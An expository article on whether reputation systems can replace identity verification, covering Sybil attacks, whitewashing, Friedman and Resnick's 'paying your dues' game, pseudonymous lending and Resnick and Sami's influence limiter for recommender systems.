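# Reputation systems as a substitute for identity verification

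## What does a reputation system do that an identity check does not?

A reputation system collects and combines information about how members of a community have behaved, then publishes the result so that other members can decide whom to trust. The best-known early example is the Feedback Forum on the auction site eBay. After each sale, the buyer and seller could rate each other +1, 0 or −1 and leave a comment, and eBay showed the running total beside each member's screen name. A buyer dealing with a seller for the first and probably only time could see how earlier buyers had fared. Researchers later proposed similar systems to help users of file-sharing networks avoid corrupted files and to identify good contributions to Wikipedia.

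A reputation system does not require anyone to know who the seller is. Ratings attach to an *identifier*, the name, key or account under which someone acts in a system. An identifier with no public link to a legal person is a *pseudonym*, and a pseudonym that its holder can replace with little or no money or effort is a *cheap pseudonym*. Many accounts on open websites are this easy to replace, since a new one takes an email address and a few minutes. The history of behaviour under one identifier is its *record*.

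The alternative, *identity verification*, ties an account to one particular person or organisation, or at least shows that its holder has no other account. A bank does the first when it asks for a passport, and a club does the second when it stamps each visitor's hand without asking for names. How far a reputation record can replace such a check depends on the check's purpose.

### What the check supplies and what the record supplies

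People want identity checks for at least three reasons. Sometimes they want one account per person, for example so that nobody is counted twice in a poll. Sometimes they want a name its holder cannot drop, so that an expelled member stays expelled. And sometimes they want someone to sue or prosecute. A check may provide one of these without the others. A hand stamp limits each person to one entry but doesn't identify anyone a court could summon. A company registration names a defendant, but the same owner can register five companies.

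The threat of a lawsuit often gives a buyer little protection. In *Cooperation Without Enforcement*, a comparison of courts and online ratings, Bakos and Dellarocas (2002) point out that electronic markets usually span several jurisdictions, and that litigation across jurisdictions is very costly and often infeasible. Someone who has lost forty dollars to a seller abroad gains little from knowing the seller's legal name. European merchants in the early Middle Ages relied mainly on networks that passed on word of a trader's conduct, and state-enforced commercial law took over only in the sixteenth century. On the account that Bakos and Dellarocas follow, the law took over because news of a trader's past was expensive to pass on and often wrong. The internet has made that news much cheaper to pass on, while the cost of lawyers and courts has changed little.

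A reputation system provides evidence of a person's past conduct and gives them something to lose. A passport does neither. It can show that a seller is Alice, but not whether she ships what she sells. People can also build up a good deal of evidence about their conduct under a pseudonym. *How online misinformation works* (2025) gives the example of @SwiftOnSecurity, a pseudonymous X account whose followers know it as a reliable source of cybersecurity advice. Whoever runs it has a reason to keep it reliable, because readers will recognise the account next time. They have less at stake than a named expert, though, since telling falsehoods under a pseudonym need not damage their reputation in ordinary life.

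Some designers match the kind of identity required to what is at stake in each exchange. *The Civilization Framework* (2026), a design for letting people's software agents deal with one another, uses three levels of identity: anonymous, persistent pseudonym (the same party each time, whoever that is) and verified identity. An anonymous agent may ask a question. To negotiate, it needs at least a persistent pseudonym, because a reputation has to attach to something that lasts. To make a binding commitment, it needs a verified identity, so that someone can be held to account.

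### Why a network cannot count its own members

In 2002, Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* why a community generally cannot enforce one account per person without an outside authority. In a *Sybil attack*, one party uses many identifiers to gain influence. The extra identifiers are called *Sybils*, after a famous psychiatric case of multiple personality.

Douceur, who worked at Microsoft Research, was thinking mainly of computers. Suppose a machine stores copies of a file on several other machines so that the file survives if one fails or cheats. It can observe the others only through the messages they send over a network, so an attacker posing as ten machines may end up holding every copy. With no trusted agency to consult, the machine can only test the others directly or rely on reports from those it has already accepted.

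A direct test sets each claimed identity a task that uses most of an ordinary machine's capacity, such as solving a puzzle within a time limit or storing a large block of incompressible data. Douceur proved two limits on such tests. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest machine the system admits can pass as ρ machines, so a network that admits old laptops must also accept many identities from an attacker with powerful hardware. The tests must also run simultaneously, because otherwise the attacker can pass them one after another with the same hardware and collect unlimited identities.

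Vouching by existing members does not reliably keep out fake identities either. Suppose a system admits a newcomer once *q* accepted members vouch for it. Attackers who number *q*, or have enough resources to pass as *q* members, can then vouch for as many invented members as they like. Even one attacker with minimal resources can create many identities if honest members do not coordinate the timing of their tests. The attacker presents a different name to each group of *q* members and gets that group to vouch for it. With 10,000 honest members and *q* = 50, this yields 10,000 / 50 = 200 identities.

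Without a central authority, Sybils stay out only if all parties have nearly equal resources, everyone tests every identity at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of faulty parties in the whole system. Douceur argued that no large network meets these conditions. This is a judgement about real networks, not a theorem, but it is hard to dispute. His model also favours the defenders, since every message from an honest machine arrives and nobody can jam the network. Some systems that seemed to work without an authority in fact relied on one. The storage system CFS derived a machine's identity partly from its internet address, and so depended on ICANN, which oversees the allocation of addresses. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* concludes that trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate Sybils completely, but adds that Douceur offers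 no method for ensuring that each party gets exactly one certificate.

The result concerns how many accounts a party can hold, not how much influence each account has. If a new account has no influence, a thousand new accounts have none either, provided that they cannot raise one another's standing. Reputation systems therefore let anyone create accounts but try to make the extra ones useless.

### The two jobs of a record

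One function of a record is to show what someone is like. Buyers who cannot tell good sellers from bad will pay only an average price, which drives the good sellers away and lowers the average further. A visible history lets buyers tell them apart. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2007) notes that a history may reveal ability, so that people can choose whether to deal with someone and on what terms. This would work even if no seller changed their conduct because of it, but it requires that the same party stay behind the identifier and that past conduct be a guide to future conduct.

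Its other job is deterrence. Here the seller's character can drop out of the picture altogether: assume that every seller would cheat if it paid, and ask whether the record makes it pay less. Bakos and Dellarocas worked this out for a simple market. Buyers bid for an item and pay in advance. The seller then either takes care, at a cost *c*, or does not. Careful sellers deliver a bad item with probability π, and careless ones with a higher probability ρ. Buyers rate honestly, and the site displays only the latest rating. Let *w* be what the second-highest bidder, whose bid sets the price, would pay for an item sure to be good, and let δ (between 0 and 1) be the weight that the seller gives to the next sale relative to this one. Sellers with a clean rating take care only if

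w / c ≥ 1 / (δ(ρ − π)²).

If δ is 0.95 and care cuts the chance of a bad item from 90% to 10%, a good item needs to be worth only about 1.6 times the cost of care. If care cuts the chance from 50% to 10%, it must be worth about 6.6 times as much. Ratings are a weak deterrent when buyers cannot tell bad faith from bad luck. Some cheating also remains above the threshold, because a seller whose last rating was negative takes care only part of the time. Litigation has losses too, since judges make mistakes and both sides pay for the trial. Bakos and Dellarocas compared the two and found that ratings produced the larger total benefit under certain conditions and litigation under others.

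### How large a fraud a record deters

The seller in that model has no way to escape a bad rating. On most websites there is one. *Whitewashing* means abandoning an identifier with a bad record and returning under a new one, and it changes what a cheat stands to lose. Write V(present) for everything the holder can expect to earn from now on under the present name, and V(fresh) for what the same person could expect starting again, after paying any entry fee. Misconduct that would ruin the present name is deterred only if

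gain from cheating < V(present) − V(fresh).

In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) state the same condition for markets in which names can be replaced: the value that misconduct destroys, plus the cost of re-entering, must be large enough relative to the immediate gain.

If a seller with an established record earns 10 more per sale than a newcomer, and a newcomer needs 30 sales to catch up, starting again costs the seller 30 × 10 = 300. Fraud is therefore profitable only if it brings in more than 300. A fraud that brings in 400 leaves the seller 100 ahead.

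The figure of 300 is a high estimate of the loss because it assumes that the newcomer earns the full 10 less on each of the 30 sales. If the gap narrows steadily instead, the loss is about 155. If buyers trace half of frauds to the seller, the expected loss on the original figures is 150. A seller who plans to retire after five more sales would lose 50. An entry fee of 100 would raise the loss from 300 to 400.

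Harsher punishment does not help if cheats can simply open new accounts. Suppose a warning on a seller's account would cost 1,000 in lost sales, while starting again under a new name would cost 300. The seller will open a new account. If the warning cost only 100, the seller would keep the old one. No penalty on the record can leave its holder worse off than starting again would. In *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, Prost (2026) draws the practical rule that a fresh identity must be worth less than a damaged one. Cheats then have reason to keep their old names, where others can see what they did.

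A seller who cannot change names can be left worse off than a newcomer. Suppose an established seller earns 25 a sale and expects to make 500 more sales. A ban costs that seller 12,500 if they cannot evade it, but only 300 if they can. To enforce the ban, the site has to recognise the same person when they return, which doesn't require their legal name. The site could instead keep names free and widen the gap between established sellers and newcomers, but honest newcomers would bear that gap too. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes this as newcomers having to "pay their dues".

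A good record also increases the other side of the inequality, the total that a seller can take before word gets round. A veteran with 20 prepaid orders of 40 each holds 800, well over the 300 at stake, while a newcomer with one such order holds 40. In Gatta and colleagues' model, a better and longer record attracts more business, which makes the name more valuable to keep and also increases the amount its holder could take.

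### Attacks on records

The discussion so far has assumed that the record is honest. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009), in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, classify attacks by the attacker's goal: self-promotion, whitewashing, slander, orchestrated attacks that combine several of these, and denial of service, which stops the system from computing or publishing scores. They treat the Sybil attack as a means of carrying out the others. *Reputation milking* is building a good record and then exploiting the trust it brings. The survey describes two forms: "traitors" do it alone, and in an "oscillation attack" teams of accounts take turns behaving well and cheating. Other papers, such as *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025), call false praise from one's own accounts "ballot stuffing" and slander "bad-mouthing".

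| Attack | What the attacker does | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Sybil attack | Acts through many identifiers at once | New identifiers cost little, and nobody checks who holds them |
| Whitewashing | Drops a bad record and returns under a new name | Newcomers stand as well as, or better than, known cheats |
| Self-promotion | Raises their own score with false praise, often from Sybils or partners | Praise requires no proof of a genuine transaction |
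| Slander | Lowers someone else's score with false complaints | Complaints weigh heavily and require no proof |
| Reputation milking | Earns a good record, then cheats for as long as it lasts | Old good conduct outweighs recent bad conduct |

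## What does it cost a community when names are free to replace?

When names are free to replace, a community that wants to deter whitewashing has to treat new names worse than old ones, even though most people behind new names have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick give the example of an online support group for about 400 parents of premature babies. In the late 1990s, a girl who gave her age as 15 deceived the group for months. When the parents found out, many stopped posting. Members agreed to give a coordinator information showing that they had a premature baby, and the suspicion discouraged some newcomers.

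Friedman and Resnick asked how much of this suspicion a community needs, and whether a better rule could spare honest newcomers from it. They used a simple game to calculate how much a community loses when names are free to replace.

### The game

In each period the players pair off at random, and the two partners choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. In a trade, defecting might mean taking the money and sending nothing. A player earns:

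| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player defects | 2 | 0 |

A player earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the partner does, but two players who both cooperate each earn more than two who both defect. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

After each period, a fraction α of the players leave for reasons of their own, and the same number join. If α is 0.1, a player stays for ten periods on average. Players don't know in advance when they will leave, so they can't plan to cheat just before leaving. Everyone can see the full history of every name, including whom its holder met and what both of them did, but they can't tell whether a new name belongs to a new person.

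Friedman and Resnick assumed perfect records to isolate the damage done when names are free to replace. No real site keeps perfect records. eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative ratings, which they apparently avoided for fear of getting one in return.

Players also make mistakes with a small probability ε, defecting when they mean to cooperate or the reverse. In online backgammon, for instance, a dropped connection can look to the opponent like a sore loser quitting. A few malicious players who enjoy spoiling the game for others have much the same effect.

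The average payoff per player per period measures how well the community does. It is 1 if everyone always cooperates and 0 if everyone always defects.

### Punishing the offender, or punishing everyone

If players cannot change names, a mild rule is enough to sustain cooperation. Players cooperate with everyone, including newcomers, except that they defect against anyone who broke the rule in the previous period. A player who cheats gains 1, but with probability 1 − α is still there in the next period and loses 2 when the partner defects. Cheating brings no net gain as long as 2(1 − α) is at least 1, which holds unless more than half the players leave each period. At α = 0.1, a cheat gains 1 and expects to lose 1.8. Mistakes do little harm, since the average payoff is still at least 0.98 if 1% of moves are mistakes.

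Reputation doesn't deter defection when names are free to replace, because a player can defect for a payoff of 2, then take a new name and meet another partner who trusts newcomers. Doing this every period earns twice what an honest player gets.

A community that cannot identify a defector can still punish everyone. Suppose all players cooperate until someone defects, and then all defect forever. Taking a new name doesn't help the defector, because nobody is left to cooperate with. If no one makes a mistake, this threat keeps everyone cooperating, and everyone fully trusts newcomers. But a single mistake ends cooperation permanently, so the long-run average payoff is 0. Friedman and Resnick add that if one malicious act could bring down a whole community, someone would do it for fun.

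A gentler version limits the punishment to a set number of periods. This can work in a small group. With 100 players and one mistake in every 1,000 moves, about one period in ten contains a mistake. With 10,000 players, there are about ten mistakes per period, and only about one period in 22,000 has none. The community would spend nearly all its time in punishment, and players who expect defection have no reason to cooperate.

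### Paying dues

The remaining option is to make a good record worth keeping. Under the rule that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", veterans cooperate with veterans and newcomers with newcomers. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran defects with probability *q*. A public random draw at the start of each period determines whether veterans defect against newcomers in that period, so everyone can tell permitted defection from cheating. A newcomer who follows the rule for one period becomes a veteran. Others always defect against a name that has broken the rule, so its owner does best to take a new name and start again as a newcomer.

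The probability *q* has to be just large enough that starting again hurts. A veteran who cheats gains 1 now. With probability 1 − α they are still playing in the next period, this time as a newcomer. If veterans are collecting dues in that period, the cheat loses in one of two ways:

- With probability 1 − α they meet a veteran and get −1 where they would have got 1, a loss of 2.
- With probability α they meet another newcomer and get 1 where, as a veteran, they would have collected 2, a loss of 1.

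The average loss is 2(1 − α) + α = 2 − α. Cheating therefore does not pay if

1 ≤ (1 − α) · q · (2 − α),

and the smallest *q* that achieves this is

q = 1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α)).

This ignores mistakes and assumes a large population; the paper's exact formula has small corrections for both. At α = 0.1, *q* is 1 / (0.9 × 1.9), or about 0.58, so veterans have to mistreat newcomers more than half the time.

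Each time a veteran does so, the newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains 1, so the community loses 1. Such meetings make up a share α(1 − α) of all the players' encounters, and multiplying by *q* gives a loss of α/(2 − α) per player per period. At α = 0.1, the average payoff is 1 − 0.1/1.9, or about 0.947. Over an expected stay of ten periods, a player earns about 9.47 instead of 10.

Nearly all of a player's loss comes in the first period, when a newcomer earns −0.05 on average, against 1 under full cooperation. After that, players earn about 1.06 a period because they now collect dues from others, and by the end of an average stay they have recovered half of that loss.

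| Share of players leaving each period (α) | Average stay in periods | How often veterans collect dues (q) | Average payoff per period | Loss per player over a stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.51 | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.58 | 0.947 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.84 | 0.824 | 0.59 |

Each player loses roughly the same amount regardless of turnover, but the community loses more when people come and go quickly, because there are more newcomers and each has less time to benefit from a record.

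When names are free to replace, newcomers often have to accept worse terms until they earn a reputation, though they are seldom openly cheated. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but ship to a known buyer at once, and new sellers may have to accept lower prices. When people traded cards for the game Magic online, the trader without an established reputation had to send their card first and hope the other would send theirs.

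The temptation to cheat in the game is also small. Even if veterans collected dues every time, a returning cheat would lose at most 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 from one period of dues at α = 0.1. A cheat who could gain 5 would accept that loss and come back. Deterring that cheat would take several periods of dues, and honest newcomers would have to go through them too.

### Why no other rule does much better

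It seems wasteful to penalize true newcomers for what returning cheats have done. Friedman and Resnick considered ways of shifting the burden, such as waiving dues after any period in which nobody defected. With 10,000 players and one mistake per 1,000 moves, that would spare newcomers about once in 22,000 periods.

Raising the dues after a period with many defections is more promising, since cheats would return to harsher treatment, but it does little to deter them in a large community, where one person's decision hardly changes the total. If ten mistakes are normal, the count often varies by three either way, so one extra defection is hard to notice. The cheat can therefore expect newcomers to be treated about as they would have been anyway. Friedman and Resnick prove that this holds for almost every player once the number of mistakes per period is large. Deterring cheats therefore requires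 a standing gap between what veterans and newcomers can expect.

The other half of the proof shows how to open that gap with the smallest loss to the community. Every defection lowers the community's total payoff by 1. When a veteran defects against a newcomer, newcomers end up 2 worse off and veterans 1 better off. When two newcomers meet and one defects, newcomers as a group lose 1 and veterans gain nothing. Dues that go to veterans therefore produce the widest gap for a given loss. Friedman and Resnick conclude that "slow-start" schemes, in which newcomers begin with low-stakes dealings, are less efficient than dues because nobody receives what the newcomers forgo.

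The resulting theorem holds for α below 0.3. For any average payoff even slightly above 1 − α/(2 − α), no equilibrium reaches that payoff if mistakes are rare enough and the population is large enough relative to 1/ε. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by switching to a different one.

Friedman and Resnick's result depends on the order in which they take two limits. They hold the mistake rate fixed while the community grows without bound, and only then let the rate shrink towards zero, so every period contains mistakes. If the rate went to zero first, mistakes would vanish before the community grew, collective punishment would work, and full cooperation would be possible with free names. A reading group of 20 people may go for months without an incident, so it can welcome strangers on the understanding that any trouble will make things worse for everyone. A marketplace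 with a million members has incidents every day, which is the case the theorem describes.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) reach a related result for randomly paired players, some of whom are "bad types" who never cooperate. Under a technical condition on how the number of bad types varies, cooperation among anonymous players is impossible in large groups. Communities can avoid this by splitting into smaller ones, but they then give up some of the gains from trade. Letting players see who their partners are helps little in this model, but letting partners talk to each other sustains cooperation in much larger groups. A fixed name helps more in Friedman and Resnick's game because it comes with a complete public history.

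People do seem to distrust newcomers when names are replaceable. *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems* (2014) reports an experiment with two markets, one of which let sellers erase their ratings and start over. Buyers in that market trusted sellers significantly less, and new sellers least of all. Sellers there were also significantly less trustworthy. In the theory, dues keep everyone as honest as before and newcomers bear the loss. Because honesty also fell in the experiment, the theoretical figure is better read as the minimum loss from free names.

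### Strangers on file-sharing networks

Members of the file-sharing networks of the early 2000s downloaded files from one another's computers, but nothing obliged them to offer any in return. Feldman and Chuang, in *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems*, cite measurements showing that about 70% of Gnutella members shared no files in 2000 and 85% in 2005. A network could give these free-riders worse service, but they could rejoin under new names.

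*Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* (Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2004) models users who differ in generosity. Each shares files if their generosity outweighs the burden of contributing, which falls for each person as more people share. In the model, penalizing all newcomers to stop whitewashing hurt the network's performance significantly only when turnover was high. In Friedman and Resnick's formula, the loss from dues also rises with turnover. Dues reduce the community's payoff by half a percent of what is possible when 1% of players leave each period, and by nearly 18% when 30% do.

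Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004) tried to avoid a fixed penalty. In *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, they simulated networks, typically of 100 users over 1,000 rounds. In each round, every user requested a file and received a request. A download added 7 points to the recipient's score and took 1 from the provider's, so full cooperation scored 6 per user per round. At the start, a third of the users always helped, and another third never helped and changed names after every transaction. The rest were reciprocators, who decided whether to help based on how much the requester had given relative to what it had taken. Users occasionally switched to whichever strategy seemed to be scoring best.

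When the reciprocators always helped strangers, cooperation failed completely, because whitewashing was the best strategy and others copied it. Refusing all strangers worked only when users shared their records of one another and the network started with some unconditional helpers. When users remembered only their own dealings, reciprocators refused each other at first and never began cooperating.

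The third policy was to help a stranger with a probability equal to the ratio of services recent strangers had provided to services they had taken. If strangers had lately provided 3 services and taken 6, the next one would get help half the time. With shared records, this policy did as well as refusal until turnover became extreme, with about 10% of users replaced after every transaction. With private memory, it did much better than refusal.

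The adaptive policy does not escape Friedman and Resnick's theorem, which concerns only equilibria in which no single player gains by cheating. Each simulated user judged strangers by a private running ratio that reflected about ten recent dealings, so one whitewasher's free download slightly reduced the next stranger's chances of getting help and had almost no effect on the whitewasher. The policy discourages whitewashing as it spreads, because strangers get less help as more people do it. That is useful on a network where people copy what works, but it is a weaker guarantee than an equilibrium of the kind the theorem covers.

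*The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, by Feldman and Chuang, examines how generous a community can be to strangers before whitewashers take over. It starts with players who remember only their own dealings and play tit-for-tat, cooperating with a stranger and then copying the partner's last move. A whitewasher exploits every one of them. If the players cooperate with strangers only some of the time, whitewashers still come out ahead at any probability above zero, because the cooperators' dealings with one another suffer too.

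With shared records, cooperators can win only if they help strangers less than half the time. Veterans in Friedman and Resnick's game likewise cooperate with newcomers no more than half the time, since *q* is never below 0.5. The exact limit in their game depends on the payoffs they chose, and a smaller temptation to defect would allow more cooperation. In both models the limit remains after the whitewashers have gone, so honest strangers are still often refused help.

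### Charging for a name

Dues act as a hidden entry fee, and a community could charge an open one instead. In Friedman and Resnick's game, a cheat would return under a new name and pay the fee with probability 1 − α, so at α = 0.1 a fee worth 1.11 deters cheating without any dues. A fee is better than a long registration form, which wastes everyone's time. If the operator shares out the fees among existing members, those who stay for an average time get back what they paid, and the community loses nothing overall.

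The payouts give people a reason to stay after they have lost interest, and anyone who leaves soon after joining will not recover the fee. The operator could instead keep the money or give it to charity. A bond that members forfeit for misconduct would spare honest members the expense, but some authority would have to judge who had misbehaved.

An entry fee is harder to set when the same sum matters more to some people than to others. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a unit of money is worth 1 in payoff to a poor player and 0.01 to a rich one, and α, the chance that a player leaves after each period, is 0.1. A rich player who cheats gains 1 and has a 90% chance of paying the fee again, so the fee must be at least 1 / (0.9 × 0.01), or about 111, to make cheating unprofitable. A poor player will pay no more than 10, because a whole stay in a fully cooperative community is worth only that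 much. A fee of 10 costs a rich player just 0.1 in payoff, so the rich would cheat at every opportunity, and no single fee can both admit the poor and deter the rich.

Charging the poor less, the usual way to keep a fee from burdening them, would require the community to know who is poor. Dues have a similar weakness when members benefit unequally, because dues high enough to restrain those who benefit most drive others away. Friedman and Resnick preferred having a trusted issuer give each person only one pseudonym, which restores full cooperation without a charge.

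A community can also combine fees with dues. Suppose that replacing a name costs 0.5, through a fee or inconvenience. At α = 0.1, veterans then need to collect dues only 32% of the time instead of 58%. *Peer-to-Peer Multimedia Sharing based on Social Norms* (2011) proposes a similar adjustment for file-sharing, giving newcomers the highest starting score at which rejoining still gains a user less than it costs. The more trouble it is to get a new name, the better a community can treat honest newcomers. Software that opens accounts automatically, which Gatta and colleagues expect in markets of AI agents, removes most of that trouble and so leaves less room to treat them well.

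Newcomers can start with a low score and still be seen. Prost simulated a publishing network in which one setting fixed a newcomer's starting rank and another controlled how many readers were deliberately shown unproven work. The starting rank determined the incentive to whitewash. This result depended on assumed parameter values, but it suggests that a site can give newcomers a chance to be noticed without also giving cheats a higher rank when they return under new names.

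### Lending to borrowers without names

*Credit and Anonymity* (Schneider and Taudien, 2024) shows that unsecured lending to pseudonymous borrowers, whom lenders cannot sue, is possible in theory even when accounts cost nothing to open. In its model, everyone can see an account's loans and repayments, but not who owns it. Borrowers leave the market at random and new ones take their place, so a blank account may belong to a first-time borrower or to someone who has just defaulted. An account's credit limit rises as it repays its loans, up to a maximum, and no one lends again to an account that has defaulted.

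Like a seller with a replaceable name, a borrower stays honest only if the debt is no larger than the loss from starting again with a blank account. If lenders offer each borrower as much as that borrower would repay, they end up unable to lend anything safely. In the simplest case, an account is either blank or good. Whichever kind a borrower has, repaying leaves them with a good account and defaulting leaves them with a blank one. Both kinds of borrower therefore lose the same amount by defaulting, so lenders can safely lend them the same amount. But then a good account is worth no more than a blank one, so borrowers lose nothing by defaulting, and the amount that lenders can safely lend is zero. Schneider and Taudien prove that the same thing happens with any number of levels of reputation.

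Lenders therefore have to offer newcomers less than the newcomers would repay. This is harder to sustain than dues because a veteran in Friedman and Resnick's game gains by mistreating a newcomer, whereas a newcomer and a lender would both agree to a larger loan. Neither takes into account that each such loan reduces the value of a good record. One remedy that Schneider and Taudien consider is to treat an account that asks for more than its limit as if it had defaulted. Honest borrowers with new accounts still get less credit than they would repay, and some of the best credit schedules in the model offer them nothing until their accounts are close to the top level.

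An account fee allows more borrowing in this model. Under Schneider and Taudien's formulas, with the parameter values they use to illustrate lending on records, a borrower with the best possible record can borrow enough for 58% of the efficient amount of goods. If the operator charges an account fee and returns it to borrowers with active accounts, this rises to 85%, from the first loan. But every borrower in the model can afford the fee, so it cannot exclude anyone as it does in the example of rich and poor players. Schneider and Taudien see free accounts as the option for platforms that want to be open to people on any budget.

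Lending on records also depends on how long a record takes to build. In the model, a borrower meets at most one lender per period, so time spent on a second account delays the first. Schneider and Taudien prove that borrowers who could build records on two accounts choose to build only one. If borrowers could approach any number of lenders at once, they would do best to open a new account for each, and lenders could not safely offer any loan. Schneider and Taudien expect that any cost of contacting another lender would prevent this, but they have not proved it.

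## How can a system limit the harm done by accounts with a short record?

Dues, fees and credit limits give people a reason to maintain a good reputation, but they do little against someone who needs an account for only an afternoon, such as a voter hired to promote one product. A system can protect itself from such accounts with an *influence limit*, a cap on how much one account can change an outcome. The cap rises or falls with the account's record.

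Recommender systems, which use some people's ratings to predict what others will like, particularly need such limits. By 2007, publishers could pay in a side market to have their articles rated highly on Digg, a site that ranked news stories by readers' votes. One simple defence is a trial period, in which the system ignores an account's votes until the account has cast, say, ten good ones. Yu, Shi and colleagues point out in *DSybil* that a fake account can cast ten good votes and then start cheating, and that those ten votes will have helped nobody because the system ignored them. A better rule is to let accounts earn influence by improving the recommendations that somebody receives.

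### Earning influence through accurate ratings

Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes a method of this kind, the influence limiter, which they first published in 2007. The system makes predictions for one user, the *target*, and gives every rater a small allowance of influence over those predictions.

Suppose that the system puts the chance that the target will like an item at *p*, and that a new rating, taken at face value, would move this to *q*. If the rater's allowance is *R*, the system moves only a fraction β of the way, where β is *R* or 1, whichever is smaller:

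new prediction = p + β(q − p).

Later the target tries the item. The outcome *o* is 1 if they liked it and 0 if they did not, and the error of a prediction is the square of its distance from *o*. The rater's allowance then becomes

R + β[(o − p)² − (o − q)²].

The expression in square brackets is how much the full move from *p* to *q* would have reduced the error. It is negative if the move would have made the prediction worse.

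If a rater has an allowance of 0.01 and their rating would raise an item's prediction from 0.5 to 0.9, the system moves the prediction only 1% of the way, to 0.504.

| | Target likes the item | Target dislikes the item |
|---|---|---|
| Error at 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| Error at 0.504 | 0.2460 | 0.2540 |
| Effect of the rating on the error | −0.0040 | +0.0040 |
| Change in the rater's allowance | +0.0024 | −0.0056 |
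| New allowance | 0.0124 | 0.0044 |

A correct rating here multiplies the allowance by 1.24. After 22 correct ratings in a row, the allowance passes 1, and from then on the system gives the rater's opinion full influence. A wrong rating multiplies the allowance by 0.44, which takes about four correct ratings to make up. A rater whose 90% predictions come true nine times in ten would typically need about 41 items to reach full influence. Someone who predicts 90% for everything when only half of the items are good typically loses about a quarter of their allowance with each item.

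A rater gains no influence by repeating what others have said. If earlier raters have already moved the prediction to 0.9, another rating that points to 0.9 leaves *p* and *q* equal, so the allowance stays the same. A rater who wants the most influence does best to rate honestly, because squared error is lowest on average when the prediction matches the true probability.

### Why the total damage has a ceiling

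The error always lies between 0 and 1, so a rating can reduce its author's allowance by at most β. Since β is never more than the allowance, the allowance never falls below zero.

The rule also gives a helpful rating less credit than the amount by which it reduced the error, and deducts more for a harmful rating than the amount by which it increased the error. In the table, the good rating reduced the error by 0.0040 and received a credit of 0.0024, while the bad one increased the error by 0.0040 and received a deduction of 0.0056. This holds for every rating because squared error is convex, so going a tenth of the way from *p* to *q* always brings at least a tenth of the improvement that the full move would bring.

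The harm an account does, minus the help it gives, can therefore never exceed its starting allowance. Resnick and Sami set that allowance at *c/n*, so an attacker with *n* accounts can do net damage of at most *c*. They call a system *(n, c)-robust* if no attacker with *n* or fewer fake identities can cause more than *c* in immediate damage, summed over all items. To limit 1,000 fake accounts to a total damage of 10, for example, each account would start with an allowance of 0.01. An attacker would do about that much total damage by moving the prediction from 0.5 to 0.9 on 18 items that the target dislikes. The proof makes no assumption about how many raters are honest, but it needs some mild technical conditions on the attack.

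This ceiling applies to an account's total harm, not to the harm it does on any single item. An account that has made 22 correct ratings has an allowance of 1.14 for bad recommendations, but it has already reduced the target's error by 1.49, so the target is still better off overall. If the 22 items were songs and the next one is a used car, though, the target may lose more money than the good ratings saved. A designer could weight each error by the item's price, so that songs earned very little credit. Another option is a fixed cap on each account's effect on every decision, as in a voting rule by Wagman and Conitzer that Resnick and Sami discuss. But a fixed cap would also limit raters who have proved reliable, and so waste more of what they know.

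The ceiling also applies to each target separately, so an attacker gets a new allowance for each one, and honest raters have to prove themselves to each one. Resnick and Sami left open how a system could safely combine the experience of many targets.

### What honest newcomers lose

A system with influence limits ignores much of the information that honest newcomers provide. In the example, counting all 22 correct ratings in full would have reduced the target's error by 5.28. With the limit, the reduction is 1.49, so the target loses 3.79 of the possible improvement.

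The information lost from honest raters grows slowly as the system is built to withstand more fake accounts. To withstand 100,000 fake accounts instead of 1,000, with the same total damage of 10, the system would have to cut the starting allowance from 0.01 to 0.0001. The honest rater would then need 43 correct ratings instead of 22. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater is at most on the order of log(*n/c*), where *n* is the number of fake accounts and *c* is the total damage.

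They also proved that no other design can do much better, because any (*n*, *c*)-robust system must, in the worst case, discard information on the order of log(*n/c*) from each genuine rater. The proof uses attackers who rate at random, since a system needs many ratings to tell an informed rater from a lucky guesser.

Coin tosses give a rough idea of why the logarithm appears. If 1,000 accounts rate items as good or bad by coin toss, about eight will be right seven times in a row. A system that can tolerate ten lucky guessers could therefore trust any account that gets its first seven answers right. With a million accounts guessing, it would have to wait for 17. Until then, it must limit the influence of informed raters as well as guessers, because their records look the same.

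### When the attacker can always open another account

A robust system must discard more information from genuine raters as an attacker gains more identities. Resnick and Sami conclude that no useful recommender can withstand an attacker with unlimited identities, because it would have to ignore every genuine rater.

Whitewashing counts as using more identities. The influence limiter cannot connect a new name with an abandoned one, so it gives the new name a full starting allowance. An attacker who uses up 1,000 names one after another can do as much damage as one who runs 1,000 accounts at once. The number *n* therefore has to cover every name the attacker will ever use, which is 365,000 for someone who opens 100 accounts a day for ten years.

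Suppose an attacker uses 100 new accounts to rate an item that the target would dislike, and all of them rate it as certain to please. Each account moves the prediction 1% of the remaining distance to 1, so together they push it from 0.5 to 0.82 and add 0.42 to the target's error. The attacker can then repeat this on the next item with 100 new accounts. If the system set its allowances for 1,000 accounts and total damage of 10, the damage after ten items is about 4.2, which is within the limit. After 100 items, the attacker has used 10,000 accounts and the damage is about 42.

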